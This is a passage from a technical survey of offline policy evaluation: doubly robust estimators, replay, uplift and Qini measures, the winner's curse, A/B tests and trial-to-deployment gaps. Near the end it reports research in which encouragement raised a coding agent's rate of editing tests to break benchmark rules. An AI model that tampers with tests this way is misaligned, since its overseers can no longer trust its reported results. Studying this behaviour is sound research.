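The weighted average makes no use of the people who don't match. An evaluator who has a model f(x, a) of the outcomes can predict the result of the agent's choice for everybody and use the matching cases only to correct the predictions:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ f(Xᵢ, π(Xᵢ)) + 1{Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} · (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)) / p(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) ].

For cases with record x, the weights cancel as before, so the correction has mean μ(x, π(x)) − f(x, π(x)). Adding the prediction f(x, π(x)) gives μ(x, π(x)), whatever f was. A bad model therefore adds noise to the estimate but does not bias it.

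Even a crude model can help. If it predicts 0.5 for all eight people whatever the action, the estimate is still 0.75, but its standard error falls from 0.37 to 0.25 because the weights now multiply prediction errors of ±0.5 instead of outcomes of 0 or 1.

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) applied this technique to choosing web content, advertisements and treatments, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) developed it further. "Doubly robust" means that the estimate is accurate if either the outcome model or the assignment model is good. An evaluator working from ordinary records may get both models wrong, but in a trial the assignment probabilities are known, so the assignment model is correct and the outcome model only has to reduce noise.

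The outcome model must not be trained on the case it is correcting. The usual solution is cross-fitting, which Athey and colleagues used with the student-aid records. It splits the data into parts and predicts the outcomes in each part with a model trained on the others.

Averaging the predictions f(X, π(X)) without the correction would overestimate the recovery rate of Agent 1 from the previous section, giving 0.505 instead of the true value of 0.475.

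### Replay for agents that learn

The proof above assumes a fixed rule, but many agents that recommend news or advertisements change with every click. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2011) evaluates such agents by replay. The evaluator goes through the trial records one at a time and shows the agent each person's characteristics. If the agent chooses the action that the trial assigned, the evaluator reveals the outcome, adds it to the agent's score and lets the agent learn from it. Otherwise, the evaluator skips the record and leaves the agent unchanged.

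When the trial chose uniformly among K actions, each record has a 1/K chance of matching the agent's choice, regardless of who the person is or what the agent has learned so far. The kept records are therefore a random sample of people, and Li and colleagues prove that any sequence of events is as likely in replay as in live use. However, replay uses about K records for every one it keeps. Yahoo's front page had about 20 articles to choose from at any moment, so 40 million recorded visits would give about two million usable ones.

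The proof assumes an endless supply of records. With a finite file, the number of matches is random, which can introduce a small bias. A long replay can also give an imprecise estimate. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and an agent permanently chooses one based on a characteristic of the first visitor that is equally likely to lead to either choice. Its expected reward is 0.5, but every replay gives either 0 or 1, however many records there are. Averaging many replays solves this problem. Estimates for ordinary learning agents vary much less between replays. When Li and colleagues replayed three such agents 100 times each on random halves of four million visits, the standard deviation of the estimated click rate was at most 2.4% of its mean.

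When a trial assigns treatments with unequal probabilities, replay needs a correction that is easy to forget. *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (Pillai, 2026) replays agents on a trial by the advertising company Criteo and justifies the method by the random assignment. But the trial showed ads to 85% of users, so plain replay keeps 85% of the users to whom an agent would show an ad and only 15% of the rest. If an agent would advertise to 10% of all users, those users make up 39% of the ones kept. The evaluator can correct this by randomly discarding all but about 18% of the kept users to whom the agent would show an ad. This leaves 15% of each group, so most of the trial data is discarded.

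### When there isn't enough for everyone

A college with staff to call half of its students, or a company with a fixed number of coupons, needs to know whom to treat first. Agents usually give each person a score, and people are treated in order from the highest score down until the staff time or coupons run out. The weighted average can estimate the value of treating the top 10%, the top 20% and so on.

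Zhao and colleagues plot these values as a "modified uplift curve". They used it on an experiment in which a European airline offered priority boarding at either €5 or €7. Each price brought in an average of €0.42 per passenger. Using data from 150,000 held-out passengers, they estimated that letting the best model choose each passenger's price would bring in €0.52 per passenger.

The ordinary uplift curve shows the gain over treating nobody. If people are in order of predicted benefit, the gain from treating the top share u is

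G(u) = u · E[Y(1) − Y(0) | top u].

An evaluator estimates G(q), the gain from treating the top-ranked fraction q of people, from the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated people in that group. The area under the curve of G(q) is called the AUUC (area under the uplift curve). The Qini coefficient is the area between this curve and the straight line from zero to G(1), which shows the expected gain from treating people in random order.

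Suppose a treatment changes the chance of a good outcome by +10 points in one third of the population, +2 in another and −6 in the last. An agent that ranks the groups correctly gains an average of 3.3 points across the population by treating the first third, 4.0 by treating the first two thirds and 2.0 by treating everyone. The AUUC is 2.8 and the area under the straight line for random targeting is 1.0, so the Qini coefficient, which is the difference between them, is 1.8.

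Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, put these measures into one family. They start from how much more the top share u benefits than the average person,

TOC(u) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | top u] − E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

which in the example is 8 points for the first third and 4 for the first two thirds. A rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, is the area under this curve after multiplying it by a weight α(u). Setting α(u) = u gives the Qini coefficient. Setting α(u) = 1 gives a measure called AUTOC, which depends much more on the very top of the list. In AUTOC, the effect on a person at the top 1% mark has a weight of 3.6 and the effect on the last person has a weight of −1, while the weights in Qini fall steadily from 0.5 to −0.5.

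The choice between Qini and AUTOC affects how easily an evaluator can detect a good ranking. Yadlowsky and colleagues simulated trials of 400 people with a perfect ranking. The ranking was easier to detect with Qini when the treatment affected most people to varying degrees, and with AUTOC when the treatment affected only a tenth of them.

If a score is unrelated to who benefits, every RATE is zero, so an estimate clearly above zero is evidence that the agent can rank people by benefit. The evaluator estimates the standard error by recomputing the RATE on many random halves of the data. Using this test, Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant evidence that any of their rules could rank patients by benefit in two large blood-pressure trials, but strong evidence in a marketing trial. The test also works for a risk score that was not designed to predict benefit.

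The problem is harder when there are several actions with different costs. *LBCF* (Ai, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with six users, a budget of 6, and a small and a large bonus that cost 1 and 2. Choosing the bonus with the better return per unit of cost for each user, then working down the ranked list until the budget is spent, yields a total gain of 92. Upgrading the first user to the large bonus and giving the fourth user nothing costs the same and yields 98. The best policy depends on tradeoffs between users' bonuses, which a single ranking of users can't represent.

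Ai and colleagues at the Chinese video company Kuaishou also object to the expected outcome metric. It counts only matching users, and policies differ in how much they spend on them. With the correct weights, this variation doesn't bias comparisons, but it does make them noisier. Their alternative, the percentage mean gain, first averages the outcomes of matching users separately for each action. It then weights each average by the share of all users to whom the policy gives that action, and reports the total as a percentage gain over the control group. In the eight-person trial, matching people average 1 in the half that the agent treats and 0.5 in the other half. The value is again 0.75, a 50% gain over the control group's 0.50. Kuaishou later tested its policies on live users as well.

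| Decision | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Choose the best action for each person, with no limit on numbers | Policy value, weighted or doubly robust |
| Treat a known share of people | Policy value or uplift at that share |
| Rank people before the share is known | AUUC or Qini coefficient |
| Find a small group with large benefits | AUTOC |
| Divide a budget among actions with different costs | Percentage mean gain, for policies with equal budgets |

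Ranking measures are unsuitable for the first of these decisions because they ignore the size of the predictions. In the example with three groups, an agent that predicts effects of +20, +12 and +4 has the same uplift curve as one that predicts the true effects of +10, +2 and −6. A clinic that treats patients with a positive predicted effect gains 4 points with the accurate agent, but only 2 with the other, because that agent's predictions are all positive and the clinic treats all three groups.

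### How often the measures disagree

*UpliftBench* (Li, 2026) tested how well these measures identify good models. The main test used 100 semi-synthetic datasets, which combined the characteristics of real infants from a health program with simulated outcomes so that every child's true treatment effect was known. Comparing six models gave 15 pairs per dataset, or 1,500 in all. Qini ranked the model with more accurate effect estimates higher in 52% of pairs (95% interval 49% to 56%), hardly better than chance. AUUC did so in 73% (69% to 76%).

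This is odd because, by the definitions above, AUUC and Qini differ only by a constant, the area under the straight line, and should always rank models in the same order. Part of the explanation is that people use the names for different formulas. The AUUC behind the 73% leaves out the factor u and is closer to AUTOC. But the AUUC in common software includes the factor and agreed with the true accuracy at least as well, so the difference must come from how the software estimates Qini. For Qini, it multiplies the difference in average outcomes by the number of treated people in the top group, rather than by the number of all people in that group, as it does for AUUC. In a small trial that treated only 19% of its participants, the number of treated people in the top group varies a good deal by chance. Li traced the disagreement to this weighting but could not reproduce the disagreement in controlled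 simulations.

It also didn't appear in two other collections of datasets with known effects, where Qini did about as well as AUUC. Qini doesn't always fail, then, but someone with a new dataset can't know in advance whether it will work. Renaudin and Martin (2021), in *About Evaluation Metrics for Contextual Uplift Modeling*, add that AUUC needs care when the groups are unequal and fails altogether when the assignment wasn't random.

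The 52% and 73% measure accuracy about effects. To measure the value of decisions, Li used data from a job-training experiment and a policy of training everyone with a positive predicted effect. Choosing a model by its estimated policy value reduced the rate of bad outcomes by 2.1 percentage points compared with choosing at random (95% interval 0.7 to 3.6). Choosing by Qini or AUUC brought no detectable improvement. Both measure ranking, so they did not reflect the models' wrong cutoffs. Setting a new cutoff on the selection data removed 81% of the loss from choosing by Qini. When the policy was to train a fixed share of people, choosing by any of the measures did better than choosing at random. This evidence is weaker than the intervals suggest, because the ten datasets were overlapping splits of one sample and the same people were used both to choose models and to score them.

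### Few matches and lucky splits

With ten equally likely actions, only a tenth of the records match any given policy. Unequal assignment can leave just as few usable records. In the Criteo trial, each user who matches because neither the trial nor the agent showed an ad has a weight of 6.7, so an agent that rarely advertises gets a score based on a small minority of the records. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes choosing a policy with somewhat lower expected value that is closer to the trial's random assignment, because avoiding large weights makes it easier to establish that the policy is an improvement.

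How an evaluator happens to split the data can also affect the result. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, examined the common practice of learning a policy on one random half of a trial and comparing it with the best single action on the other half. They repeated this 100 times on a trial that gave patients with chronic depression a drug, psychotherapy or both. Earlier analyses had found no benefit from tailoring the treatment, yet 8% of the splits showed a statistically significant benefit. In a job-training trial whose outcomes they had altered so that tailoring helped, 11% of the splits did not detect the benefit.

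Their own test divides the data into six parts, learns the policy on some, fits the outcome model on others and makes a doubly robust comparison on another. It rotates the parts through these roles, repeats the procedure over many random divisions and averages the results. The test showed no significant benefit in the depression trial and a clear one in the altered job-training data.

### Picking the best of many agents

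The estimate for one fixed agent is right on average. The highest of many estimates is too high on average, an effect called the winner's curse, because the top-scoring agent has probably been lucky as well as good.

The kidney-alert trial illustrates how much the best-scoring agent's value can be overestimated. Suppose agents are scored on 30% of the trial's records, or about 1,800 patients, of whom about 79% had a good outcome. Suppose also that alerts have no effect and that every agent decides by coin flip whom to alert. Each agent's true value is then 79%, but the best of ten would be expected to score about 1.5 percentage points too high, the best of a hundred 2.4 points and the best of a thousand 3.1 points. The trial's designers had hoped that alerts would reduce bad outcomes by 4.9 points, so a developer who tested a thousand useless agents could expect the best one to appear to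 achieve most of that benefit by luck.

The remedy is again to hold back some records, this time using them neither to train the agent nor to choose it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* confirms that weighted estimates avoid the winner's curse if the developer never uses the test outcomes to build the policy. Holding records back removes this bias from the score, but it doesn't improve the agent, and it leaves fewer records each for training, selection and testing.

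An evaluator who relies on a prediction model alone can get a biased score, even with fresh records. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) considers an evaluator who has separate training and held-out samples for the model that builds the policy and for the model that scores it. If the scoring model is systematically wrong about certain people, it is wrong about them in every sample, so separating the samples does not remove the bias. Random assignment with known probabilities avoids this problem, because the evaluator can correct the model's errors using the real outcomes of patients whose assigned treatment matched the policy's choice.

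### Screening in a simulated deployment

In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) used trial records to decide whether an agent that adapts to each person is worth deploying. They simulated six trials, each with 3,000 people and two equally likely actions. The trials ranged from one where everyone responded alike to others where the better action depended on one or two characteristics. They ranked four adaptive agents and several fixed policies by doubly robust estimates, then ran the same policies for 500 steps in a simulator.

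The screening correctly indicated whether adaptive agents would outperform fixed policies. When the better action depended on which of three groups a person belonged to, the adaptive agents achieved average outcomes of 0.69 to 0.71 in the simulator, compared with about 0.47 for the fixed policies. When everybody responded alike, always choosing the better action did as well as any adaptive agent. The ranking among the adaptive agents was much less reliable. In one setting, an adaptive agent scored 0.720 and the best possible policy scored 0.678, a difference that only chance can explain. The agents were also frozen for the offline estimates but kept learning in the simulator.

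Alves and colleagues call the simulation a best case because it drew outcomes from exactly the same probabilities as the trial records. They also applied the offline step to real data. The adaptive agents had clearly higher estimated values in the Criteo trial but not in an email-marketing trial, where the extra complexity did not seem worthwhile. They had no simulator for these datasets and did not deploy the agents, so neither recommendation has been tested on new people.

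## Reusing a trial compared with randomizing the agent itself

A trial that randomized actions and a trial that randomizes the agent can both estimate the difference in average outcome between two policies, provided that people carry out the agent's choices exactly and that an action has the same effect whether it was chosen at random or by an agent. Reusing the first kind of trial often looks far more precise, but much of that advantage comes from leaving out people for whom both policies choose the same action. An evaluator can often leave them out when analyzing a randomized deployment too.

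### Cases on which two policies agree

Companies often test a new targeting rule against the existing one in a "champion versus challenger" experiment. The company randomly assigns each customer to one of the two rules, which chooses the customer's offer, and compares the average results. Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis (2020), in *Efficiently Evaluating Targeting Policies*, recommend randomizing the offers instead. The company can then evaluate any rule on the same records, including rules it designs after the experiment. They also recommend identifying the customers for whom both rules choose the same offer. Switching rules changes nothing for these customers, so their outcomes add only noise to the comparison.

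Take two policies that choose between two actions and differ on 10% of people, and let σ² be the variance of the outcome. In a champion–challenger experiment with n people, each policy gets n/2 of them, so each average has a variance of 2σ²/n. The variance of the difference is

2σ²/n + 2σ²/n = 4σ²/n.

Now suppose that a trial of n people assigned the two actions by coin flip. The policies disagree on about 0.1n people, of whom 0.05n got each action. The difference between these two groups has a variance of 40σ²/n, which is large, but it describes only a tenth of the population. Averaged over everybody, the difference is a tenth as large and its variance a hundredth:

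0.1² × (σ²/0.05n + σ²/0.05n) = 0.4σ²/n.

If the policies disagree on a share d of people, the variance is 4dσ²/n. At a hospital that currently sends no kidney alerts, d is the share of patients for whom the agent would send one.

Suppose 21% of patients have a bad outcome, as in the first kidney trial, and a new policy lowers this risk by five percentage points for the 10% of patients it treats differently. The overall rate then falls by half a percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, the champion–challenger experiment needs about 208,000 patients, while the trial that randomized the actions needs about 21,000.

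Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024) likewise find in *Δ-OPE* that the difference in value between two recommendation policies is often easier to estimate precisely than the value of either one.

Randomizing the actions, however, means that half of the people on whom the policies agree, or 45% of everyone in the example, get the action that both policies advise against. If only these two policies matter, the evaluator can flip a coin just for the 10% of people on whom the policies disagree and give everyone else the agreed action. The variance is still 0.4σ²/n, but the records would be of little use for evaluating a third policy that differs from both.

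### The same saving in a randomized deployment

A champion–challenger experiment already works this way. It randomly assigns each person one policy's choice or the other's, so the assignment doesn't affect the action when the two choices are the same. An evaluator who knows what both policies would have chosen for each person can set aside the cases where they agree and also get a variance of 0.4σ²/n. The whole tenfold gap in this example therefore comes from the analysis, not the design.

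Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, proves a general version for policies that choose their actions with some randomness. An A/B test is a randomized deployment of two versions of an online system. Let p be the share of people assigned to policy π, with the rest assigned to policy π′. A person with record x then gets action a with probability

π₀(a | x) = p·π(a | x) + (1 − p)·π′(a | x).

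Each outcome gets the weight

[π(a | x) − π′(a | x)] / π₀(a | x),

which is zero if the two policies were equally likely to choose the action. With a suitable constant subtracted from the outcomes, the weighted average never has a higher variance than the ordinary difference in means. If the policies never choose the same action, the two methods are equivalent.

*Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde, 2025) derives the same weights for users who interact with a system repeatedly. In its simulations with ten actions and two equal groups, the variance fell about 19-fold for similar policies, 2.8-fold for moderately different ones and 1.1-fold for very different ones. Jeunen's evidence also comes from simulations, so these figures are a poor guide to the gain on a particular platform. An equal split of traffic isn't always best. When Jeunen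 compared a cautious policy, which nearly always chose one safe action, with one that explored 100 actions, assigning 81% of the traffic to the exploratory policy cut the variance by 18%.

Randomizing the agent can be more precise when there are many possible actions. If a trial chose uniformly among K actions, only one in K of the people on whom the two policies disagree got the action a given policy recommends, so the variance is 2Kdσ²/n. In a champion–challenger experiment, everyone gets the action chosen by one of the policies, and the variance among the people on whom they disagree is 4dσ²/n regardless of the number of actions. With twenty actions, the trial's variance is ten times as large. The trial's remaining advantage is that its records can be reused to score many other agents.

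To set aside cases where the two policies agree, the evaluator must know what each would have done. This is easy when both are software that can run on every record, but usually impossible when the control group is doctors using their own judgment, because nobody knows what they would have done for the patients in the agent's group. Language models pose a different problem, because the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its many word fragments. Jeunen notes that this product can require a lot of computation and be numerically unstable.

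Long sequences of decisions also reduce the overlap. Sakhi and colleagues give an example in which one policy never takes a certain action and the other takes it with a small probability at every step. If that probability is 1%, only about 5% of the second policy's runs avoid the action for 300 steps. Almost no run is then plausible under both policies, and the weighted estimate is hardly better than the ordinary difference in means. Sakhi and colleagues use methods designed for past data to make A/B tests more precise, but say that these methods cannot generally replace the tests.

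### A rule compared with treating people at random

Li and Imai (2024), in *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning*, found a case in which reusing a trial is more precise even though nobody sets aside any cases. They consider how much a policy gains by choosing the right people, compared with treating the same share of people at random. If q is the share that policy π treats, this gain is

V(π) − q·E[Y(1)] − (1 − q)·E[Y(0)].

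The population average prescriptive effect is the gain from treating the people a rule selects, minus the gain from treating the same share of people at random. In the earlier example with three equal groups and effects of +10, +2 and −6 points, treating the first two groups gains 4.0 points and treating a random two-thirds of people gains 1.3, so the prescriptive effect is about 2.7 points.

To measure this effect by randomizing the rule, an evaluator follows the rule for half of the people and flips a coin to decide treatment for the rest. The evaluator can instead run an ordinary trial, which treats a random half of everybody, and work out afterwards whom the rule would have treated. Li and Imai give two reasons why the ordinary trial can be more precise. First, randomizing the rule adds noise because it takes two rounds of random assignment, one to decide who follows the rule and one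 to decide which of the others get treated. Second, it uses only some of the people for each part of the estimate, while the ordinary trial uses all of them.

In a simple case, the ordinary trial gives half the standard error that randomizing the rule does. Suppose the rule treats half of the people, and outcomes have mean zero and variance σ² regardless of a person's characteristics or treatment. Randomizing the rule gives two groups of n/2 people, and the difference between their average outcomes has a variance of 4σ²/n. In the ordinary trial, the estimate is half the difference in average outcome between people whose assignment matched the rule and people whose assignment did not, so its variance is σ²/n.

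Li and Imai's simulation gave a similar result. They took the characteristics of 4,802 cases from a 2016 data-analysis competition and simulated the outcomes, rather than running both designs on real people. With samples of 500, the standard error from randomizing the rule was more than twice that from the ordinary trial, so randomizing the rule would need more than four times as many people to reach the same precision.

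Their proof requires both designs to use equal groups and the rule to assign people correctly on average. This means that the people it would treat do at least as well under treatment as the people it would not treat, and that the people it would not treat do at least as well without treatment as the people it would treat. The sum of a person's two potential outcomes must also average zero within each of these two groups. An evaluator can make the overall average zero by subtracting a constant from every outcome, but the two group averages will still differ if the rule mainly treats very sick patients, who do worse than others with or without treatment.

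Li and Imai warn that the result may not hold for groups of unequal size. In the simple case above, the ordinary trial loses its advantage if it gave one of the two actions to less than about 7% of people. Much of the advantage also depends on how the evaluator analyzes the deployment. If the evaluator randomized the rule and used Jeunen's weights, the variance would fall to 1.33σ²/n, compared with σ²/n for the ordinary trial.

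The result does not extend to the policy value. Li and Imai see no sense in designing a randomized trial around that measure, since it involves no comparison. An evaluator who wants only the policy value can give the agent to all n people and average their outcomes, with a variance of σ²/n. A trial with two equally likely actions estimates it with a variance of 2σ²/n, because only half of the assignments match the agent's choices. But giving everyone the agent leaves no control group, so the average does not show whether the agent helped.

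### What only a randomized deployment measures

In the champion–challenger example, the people on whom the policies disagree account for 0.4σ²/n of the variance, and the people on whom they agree account for the other 3.6σ²/n. Leaving out the second group is justified only if the agents affect people solely through the actions they choose. But an agent may also respond slowly, present its advice confusingly or take up the attention of staff, and any of these can affect a patient for whom both agents recommend the same thing. The ordinary difference in means captures these effects because it includes the second group, which also makes it noisier.

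Trial records can't include the effects of deploying the agent, because the agent played no part in the trial. They show what happened after an alert or a discount, but not what happens when a particular group of users works with the agent through its interface and sometimes departs from its advice. An evaluator can subtract known costs, such as a fee per prediction, from an estimate based on trial records, but generally has to deploy the agent to learn how much staff time it takes up or what other work it displaces.

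Two versions of one system usually have the same users and interface, so it is fairly safe to assume that only their choices differ. That assumption is much less plausible when comparing an agent with no agent.

If people are randomly assigned to the two agents, those for whom both agents would choose the same action also provide a check. Their average outcomes should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. A clear difference would mean that something other than the chosen action affects outcomes, and that estimates based only on people for whom the agents disagree miss part of the deployment effect.

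### Randomizing interventions inside an AI agent's run

An AI agent working on a long task makes many decisions, and a person or another model could intervene at any of them. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) randomizes these interventions while the agent works. In its experiments, each case is one run of the agent, the action is an intervention such as a review, and a policy determines which steps to review.

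In one of the tests, τ-bench Retail, a customer-support agent handled orders for simulated customers. Whenever the agent proposed a tool call, such as canceling an order, a coin flip decided whether the call went ahead at once or went to a reviewer, the model GPT-6 Luna. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. The outcome was whether the agent completed the task.

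Sawarni and colleagues define three effects:

- The *blip with randomized continuation* is the effect of one review when coin flips still decide all later reviews.
- The *blip with no-treatment continuation* is the effect of one review when no later reviews take place.
- The *policy gain* is the effect of following a review policy for the whole run, compared with never reviewing.

Suppose that every run contains one fatal mistake, and that a review at either of two points would fix it. If a coin flip decides whether the second point is reviewed, reviewing the first raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%, a blip of 50 percentage points. Without a later review, it raises the chance from 0% to 100%, a blip of 100 percentage points. At the second point, the blip averages 50 percentage points, because half of the runs get there with the mistake already fixed. Reviewing both points instead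 of neither raises the chance of success by 100 percentage points, but the two no-treatment blips add up to 150.

The blip with randomized continuation is the easiest effect to estimate, because the data already contain the right comparison. A doubly robust estimate that uses the known probability of one half does not require a correct model of the agent's behavior. The other two effects are harder to estimate because few long runs follow a given policy throughout. In a run with ten proposed calls, the coin flips match the policy at every step with probability 1 in 1,024, so about two of 2,280 such runs would match.

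Sawarni and colleagues therefore model the effect of each review as a function of the run so far, using features such as the proposed tool and earlier errors. Let Aₜ be 1 if the call at step t got a review and 0 otherwise, let π(Hₜ) be 1 if the policy would review it given the history Hₜ, and let b(Hₜ; π) be the effect of that review if later steps follow the policy. Then

V(π) = E[Y + Σₜ (π(Hₜ) − Aₜ) · b(Hₜ; π)].

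The formula starts from the observed outcome, adds the effect of each review the policy would have made but the coin did not assign, and subtracts the effect of each review the coin assigned but the policy would have skipped. This uses every run, but the estimate depends on having the right model for b. If the model is wrong, more runs will not necessarily correct the error.

They checked this method by running nine policies directly, 456 times each, on an agent based on the small model GPT-5 nano. Each policy reviews one type of tool call, such as looking up order details. They compared the results with estimates from 2,280 separate runs with randomized reviews. Both methods gave a positive estimated gain for all nine policies, and the two 95% intervals overlapped for each policy. For eight of the nine, the direct estimate fell inside the interval from the randomized reviews.

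This is encouraging, but the test is loose. The margin of error on a success rate from 456 runs can be nearly five percentage points either way, and noise in the never-review baseline adds to it, so the check could miss moderate errors in the model. The direct runs also used simulated customers, and Sawarni and colleagues report no such check for their other two benchmarks.

On one of these, ToolSandbox, the agent operates a simulated phone. Reviewing calls to a tool that builds timestamps raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6), while the average effect for all time and calculation tools was only 1.8 points (−0.2 to 3.8). But Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 overlapping groups of calls and did not adjust the intervals for the number of groups. Even if reviews had no effect, we would expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero. Sawarni and colleagues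 suggest using such results to choose targets for new randomized trials.

The same design can also measure the effects of harmful interventions. On ImpossibleBench, a coding benchmark with some contradictory requirements, the agent received one of two messages by coin flip after a failed attempt, either a neutral note or encouragement to break the rules by editing the tests. The encouragement raised the rate of detected violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure (interval 0.6 to 6.1) and by 9.4 points after the fifth (interval 2.9 to 15.9), when the agent had one attempt left.

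## What must stay the same between the trial and the deployment

The comparison of the two designs assumed that an action has the same effect in the trial and in the deployment. This assumption can fail in several ways, and collecting more records from the same trial fixes none of them.

### A sum of gaps

Suppose an online shop has an agent that chooses customers' coupons, and the shop randomly picks which cities get it. Let D̂ be the gain in sales that the shop estimated from an earlier coupon trial, and D the deployment effect, which is the actual difference in sales between cities with and without the agent. We can get from D̂ to D by changing one thing at a time and noting the gain after each change. The figures are invented.

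| Gain in sales per customer | Value | Gap from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| D̂: estimate from the trial records | €6.0 | |
| D₀: average estimate over many repetitions of the trial | €5.5 | 0.5 (chance) |
| D₁: true gain under the trial's conditions | €6.0 | −0.5 (coverage) |
| D₂: with the deployment's coupons, counting the sales the shop cares about | €4.0 | 2.0 (action and outcome) |
| D₃: for the deployment's customers | €3.0 | 1.0 (population) |
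| D₄: at the time of the deployment | €2.5 | 0.5 (time) |
| D₅: when the agent chooses for a whole city at once | €1.5 | 1.0 (interference) |
| D: when staff and customers respond to the agent in their own way | €1.0 | 0.5 (use) |

The total difference is the sum of the gaps:

D̂ − D = (D̂ − D₀) + (D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) + (D₃ − D₄) + (D₄ − D₅) + (D₅ − D).

This equation always holds, because the intermediate terms cancel. It is useful because each gap is zero under a different assumption, and an evaluator can examine each assumption separately. Only the chance gap shrinks as the trial grows, and the usual confidence interval accounts only for that gap. Gaps can have opposite signs, so an estimate may be right because two errors happen to cancel.

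A difference between the trial and the deployment doesn't matter for choosing between two agents if it affects both in the same way. For example, if the new customers respond half as strongly to every coupon, both agents' gains are halved and their ranking stays the same.

### Coverage

Positivity must hold for every action the agent may choose in each kind of case. The trial that Ai and colleagues used at Kuaishou had seven incentive groups with different bonuses. If an agent offered a bonus of another size, no user in the records would have received it.

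Missing coverage is harder to notice when it affects only some people. Suppose a drug trial gave everyone over 80 the placebo, but an agent would give them the drug. These patients make up 10% of the total, and 60% of them would recover on the drug. None of them received the treatment the agent would choose, so they add nothing to the weighted average, and the estimated recovery rate is six percentage points too low. Dividing by the sum of the weights avoids this error, but the result then describes only patients aged 80 and under.

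An evaluator can check coverage by looking up the assignment probability of the agent's choice for every record. As a second check, the average of the weights, 1{A = π(X)}/p(A | X), should be close to the share of cases in which the trial could have assigned the agent's choice, which is 0.9 in this example and 1 with full coverage. An average far from that share suggests the recorded probabilities are wrong.

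The evaluator can make the agent follow current practice wherever the trial did not test the agent's choice, or can report a range for the policy value. If the covered 90% of patients contribute 0.50 to the policy value, the true value is between 0.50 and 0.60, because the recovery rate of the other 10% is between 0 and 1. A model could narrow the range by extrapolating from 75-year-olds to 85-year-olds, but the trial has no records to check that extrapolation against.

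### The same action and the same outcome

If a hospital sends the first Yale trial's pop-up warning to a nurse as a text message, it is using a different action from the one the trial tested. Versions of an action can differ a lot. According to the review *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, Iniesta and colleagues found that models trained on patients taking the antidepressant escitalopram explained almost none of the variation in outcomes among patients taking another, nortriptyline, and vice versa. Trial records that listed both drugs only as "antidepressant" would hide this difference.

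The evaluator can check whether versions of an action differ in their effects by comparing the doses, wordings or sites within the trial. If the effects vary, the evaluator can treat each version as a separate action, though this leaves fewer records for each. Testing a version that the trial never used requires a new trial, which can be small if the evaluator only wants to rule out a large difference.

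The outcome measured in the trial can also differ from the one that matters in deployment. A trial often records a few weeks, while the user cares about years. Suppose a coupon produces four extra sales per 100 customers in the week of the trial, but three of those four customers would otherwise have bought the same thing a month later. The gain over the year is then only one sale. An agent that ranks customers by the weekly effect would favor those whom the coupon merely prompts to buy sooner.

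If the shop can still identify the trial's customers, it can look up what they bought afterwards. Otherwise, it may have to combine two sources of data. *A Bracketing Relationship for Long-Term Policy Evaluation* (2024) describes the usual setup, in which the trial data contain the action and the short-term outcome, and ordinary records of other people contain both of these and the long-term outcome. Confounding can distort effects estimated from the ordinary records, but the analyst can measure the short-term distortion by comparing the estimate with the trial's. If the ordinary records suggest nine extra sales in the first week and the trial found four, confounding accounts for the other five. The analyst must still make an assumption about how much confounding distorts the long-term effect. The method also requires that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same distribution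 of potential outcomes in both datasets.

### The same population

Suppose that 80% of a trial's patients are under 65, and that the treatment raises their chance of recovery by 10 points but lowers that of older patients by 5. Treating everyone gains an average of 7 points in the trial. At a hospital where 70% of patients are older, it loses half a point:

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5.

The evaluator can correct for this by giving each trial record the weight q(x)/p(x), where q(x) is the share of patients of that type at the hospital and p(x) is their share in the trial. Younger patients get a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and older ones 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The weighted average is then −0.5, the correct value for the hospital. But it depends heavily on the few older patients in the trial, so a trial of 1,000 patients gives about as much precision as 390 patients from the hospital would.

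Reweighting works only if patients with the same recorded characteristics respond the same way in the trial and the deployment. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) tested this assumption on 680 social-science studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated experiments on 25 hypotheses. Results differed between sites more than chance would explain, even though the projects tried to control how the sites ran the experiments. Measured differences between participants explained little of this variation, and prediction intervals that corrected only for those differences missed a new site's result too often. The measured differences did help indicate how large the unexplained differences might be, and intervals based on this relationship were more reliable.

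Ek and Zachariah (2023), in *Externally Valid Policy Evaluation from Randomized Trials Using Additional Observational Data*, offer another partial remedy. Their method models how people came to be in the trial, using the characteristics of people in the target population. The evaluator must specify how wrong this model might be, and the method gives limits on the policy's outcomes that hold for any error within that range. A cautious range may make the limits too wide to settle the decision.

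### Schizophrenia models tested in other trials

If an evaluator has several trials, the most direct check is to build the agent on some and test it on another. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues did this in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), using five international trials that randomly assigned people with schizophrenia to an antipsychotic drug or a placebo. One trial enrolled teenagers, one enrolled older adults, one enrolled adults in their first episode of illness, and two enrolled adults with chronic illness. All five used the same symptom scale, and 1,513 patients had the necessary data.

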